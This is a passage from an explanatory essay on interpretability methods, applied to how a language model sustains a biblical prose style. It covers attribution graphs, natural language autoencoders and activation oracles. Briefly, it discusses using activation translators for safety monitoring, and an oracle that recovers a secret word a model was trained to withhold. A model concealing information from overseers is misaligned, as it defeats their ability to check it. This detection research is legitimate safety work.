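Anthropic acknowledges that the graphs also capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short and simple prompts, and that some of what they show may be an artefact of the tools. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The original graphs also did not explain each head's attention pattern. For verse 12, such a graph could show that a head carried information about "-eth" from verse 3, but not why the head attended to verse 3. Whether the request directs that attention is one of the main things an explanation of style would need to settle. Anthropic later published an extension that also traces attention.

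At the time, a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours to interpret. A 600-token story would need 600 graphs. At three hours each, interpreting them would take 1,800 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. The later graphs would also have to cover a much longer context.

### A style is more than the next word

Most of these methods measure success by the next token, for example by comparing the scores of "cometh" and "comes". This suits a question with one right answer, but a style allows many good choices. The next verse might have no verb ending in "-eth" and still be good biblical style. Other features of the style can only be measured over a whole passage, such as how often "and" appears or whether "its" is absent.

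Testing a single token can also understate a head's effect on a whole page, because errors accumulate. Consider a page with 200 words that each need a period form instead of a modern one, where the model's errors are independent. If disabling a head lowered the chance of the right form from 99.9% to 99.5% for each word, the chance of a page without any modernisms would fall from 82% to 37%.

Single-token tests also hold the earlier text fixed. At verse 12, that text is eleven verses of good biblical prose, so "cometh" may stay likely even after an intervention that would have ruined verse 1. A better test would apply the intervention from the first word, let the model write many complete stories, and count the features of the style in each paragraph. This would take much more computation, and somebody would have to decide which features to count.

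### Translating activations into text

The leading research groups have largely stopped trying for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to break networks down into readable components and describe how these interact, but by December 2026 it was focusing on work that could help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to use it in monitoring, though not as a primary line of defence.

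The best-known translation method is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives one activation, h, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a short description of it in English.
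2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Its attempt is ĥ.
3. Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h.

The usual measure of success is

share recovered = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Translators for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8, each working on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

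The score measures how well a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is true. Suppose that just before "cometh" in verse 12, the translator writes, "An archaic verb is next, because the user asked for the King James Bible." It could also have written, "An archaic verb is next, because the earlier verses use them." These are rival explanations of how the style persists, but both may identify the activation mainly through the words "archaic verb". Šekrst and Geld argue that a false explanation can score as well as a true one if its wording leads to the same region of activation space.

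In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether one released translator's own reconstructor could tell right descriptions of activations from wrong ones. The reconstructor ranked the right description above a description of another conversation's activation in all 320 comparisons. When the wrong description differed from the right one by a single false claim, the reconstructor ranked the right one higher in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is hardly distinguishable from chance. The false claims were about the conversation, so anyone can check them. Denamganaï didn't test claims about why the model is about to use a word, which are harder to verify.

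Editing a description provides a stronger check. When Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activation at the line break mentioned the rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. The same procedure could test style, for example by changing "biblical" to "newspaper" in a description and checking whether the style of the next verse changes to match. If it did, that would show that the activation affects the style, but the description's explanation of why the model chose that style would still need a separate test.

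Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods, because the translator's output sometimes includes false details. The translator also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so translating a whole story token by token would take a lot of compute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a tool that needs less compute, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there, but it returns words instead of explanations.

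No published study appears to have used any of these translators on literary style. The nearest case concerns the language of an answer, which, like a style, affects every sentence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, and in one example the translator's descriptions indicated that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This helped the researchers trace the problem to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

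Other translators could be useful for style but have their own problems. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about another model's activations, and it could name a secret word that the other model had learned not to say. One might ask such an oracle which style the next verse will have. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and base its answer on that text. If it recovered "cried unto the porter", it could answer "King James" even if the original model had never represented the style as a whole. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) translated the difference between two activations, which often revealed a secret word in the same kind of test. An obvious next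 step would be to try this on a biblical and a modern telling of one story, since the shared content should mostly cancel out.

### Is a statistical account enough?

Perhaps nobody needs to look inside the network. On this view, a model writes biblical prose because its training makes such prose the most probable continuation of the request, and the rest is engineering detail. The Bayesian account explains why a passage settles into one style and why including samples of the style helps. That is enough explanation for someone deciding whether to paste a chapter of Genesis into the prompt, and research on attention heads has so far produced no better advice.

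The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes behavioural analysis, which relates inputs to outputs, from mechanistic analysis, which studies what happens in between, as The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* reports. The main argument for mechanistic analysis is that different mechanisms can behave alike in familiar cases and differently elsewhere. A model that represents the King James style as a whole and one that copies recent word endings could write equally good first pages. They might differ when the biblical narrative resumes after a long modern letter, because the second model would have no recent biblical endings to copy. The martingale tests showed that the statistical account is also only approximate. Part of the error came from how transformers encode position, so predicting where such an account will fail requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

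Behavioural experiments can still reveal a good deal about mechanisms. Šekrst and Geld retell the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Without examining the horse's brain, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, so the horse must have been responding to the questioner's posture. Similarly, deleting the style request after verse 5 would show how long the style lasts without it.

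But that experiment couldn't show whether the model normally attends to the request itself or relies on information already copied from it into the activations of later tokens, because deleting the request and rerunning the model removes both. To separate the two, researchers would have to block attention to the request after verse 5 while leaving the activations of the first five verses unchanged, which requires access to the model's internals.
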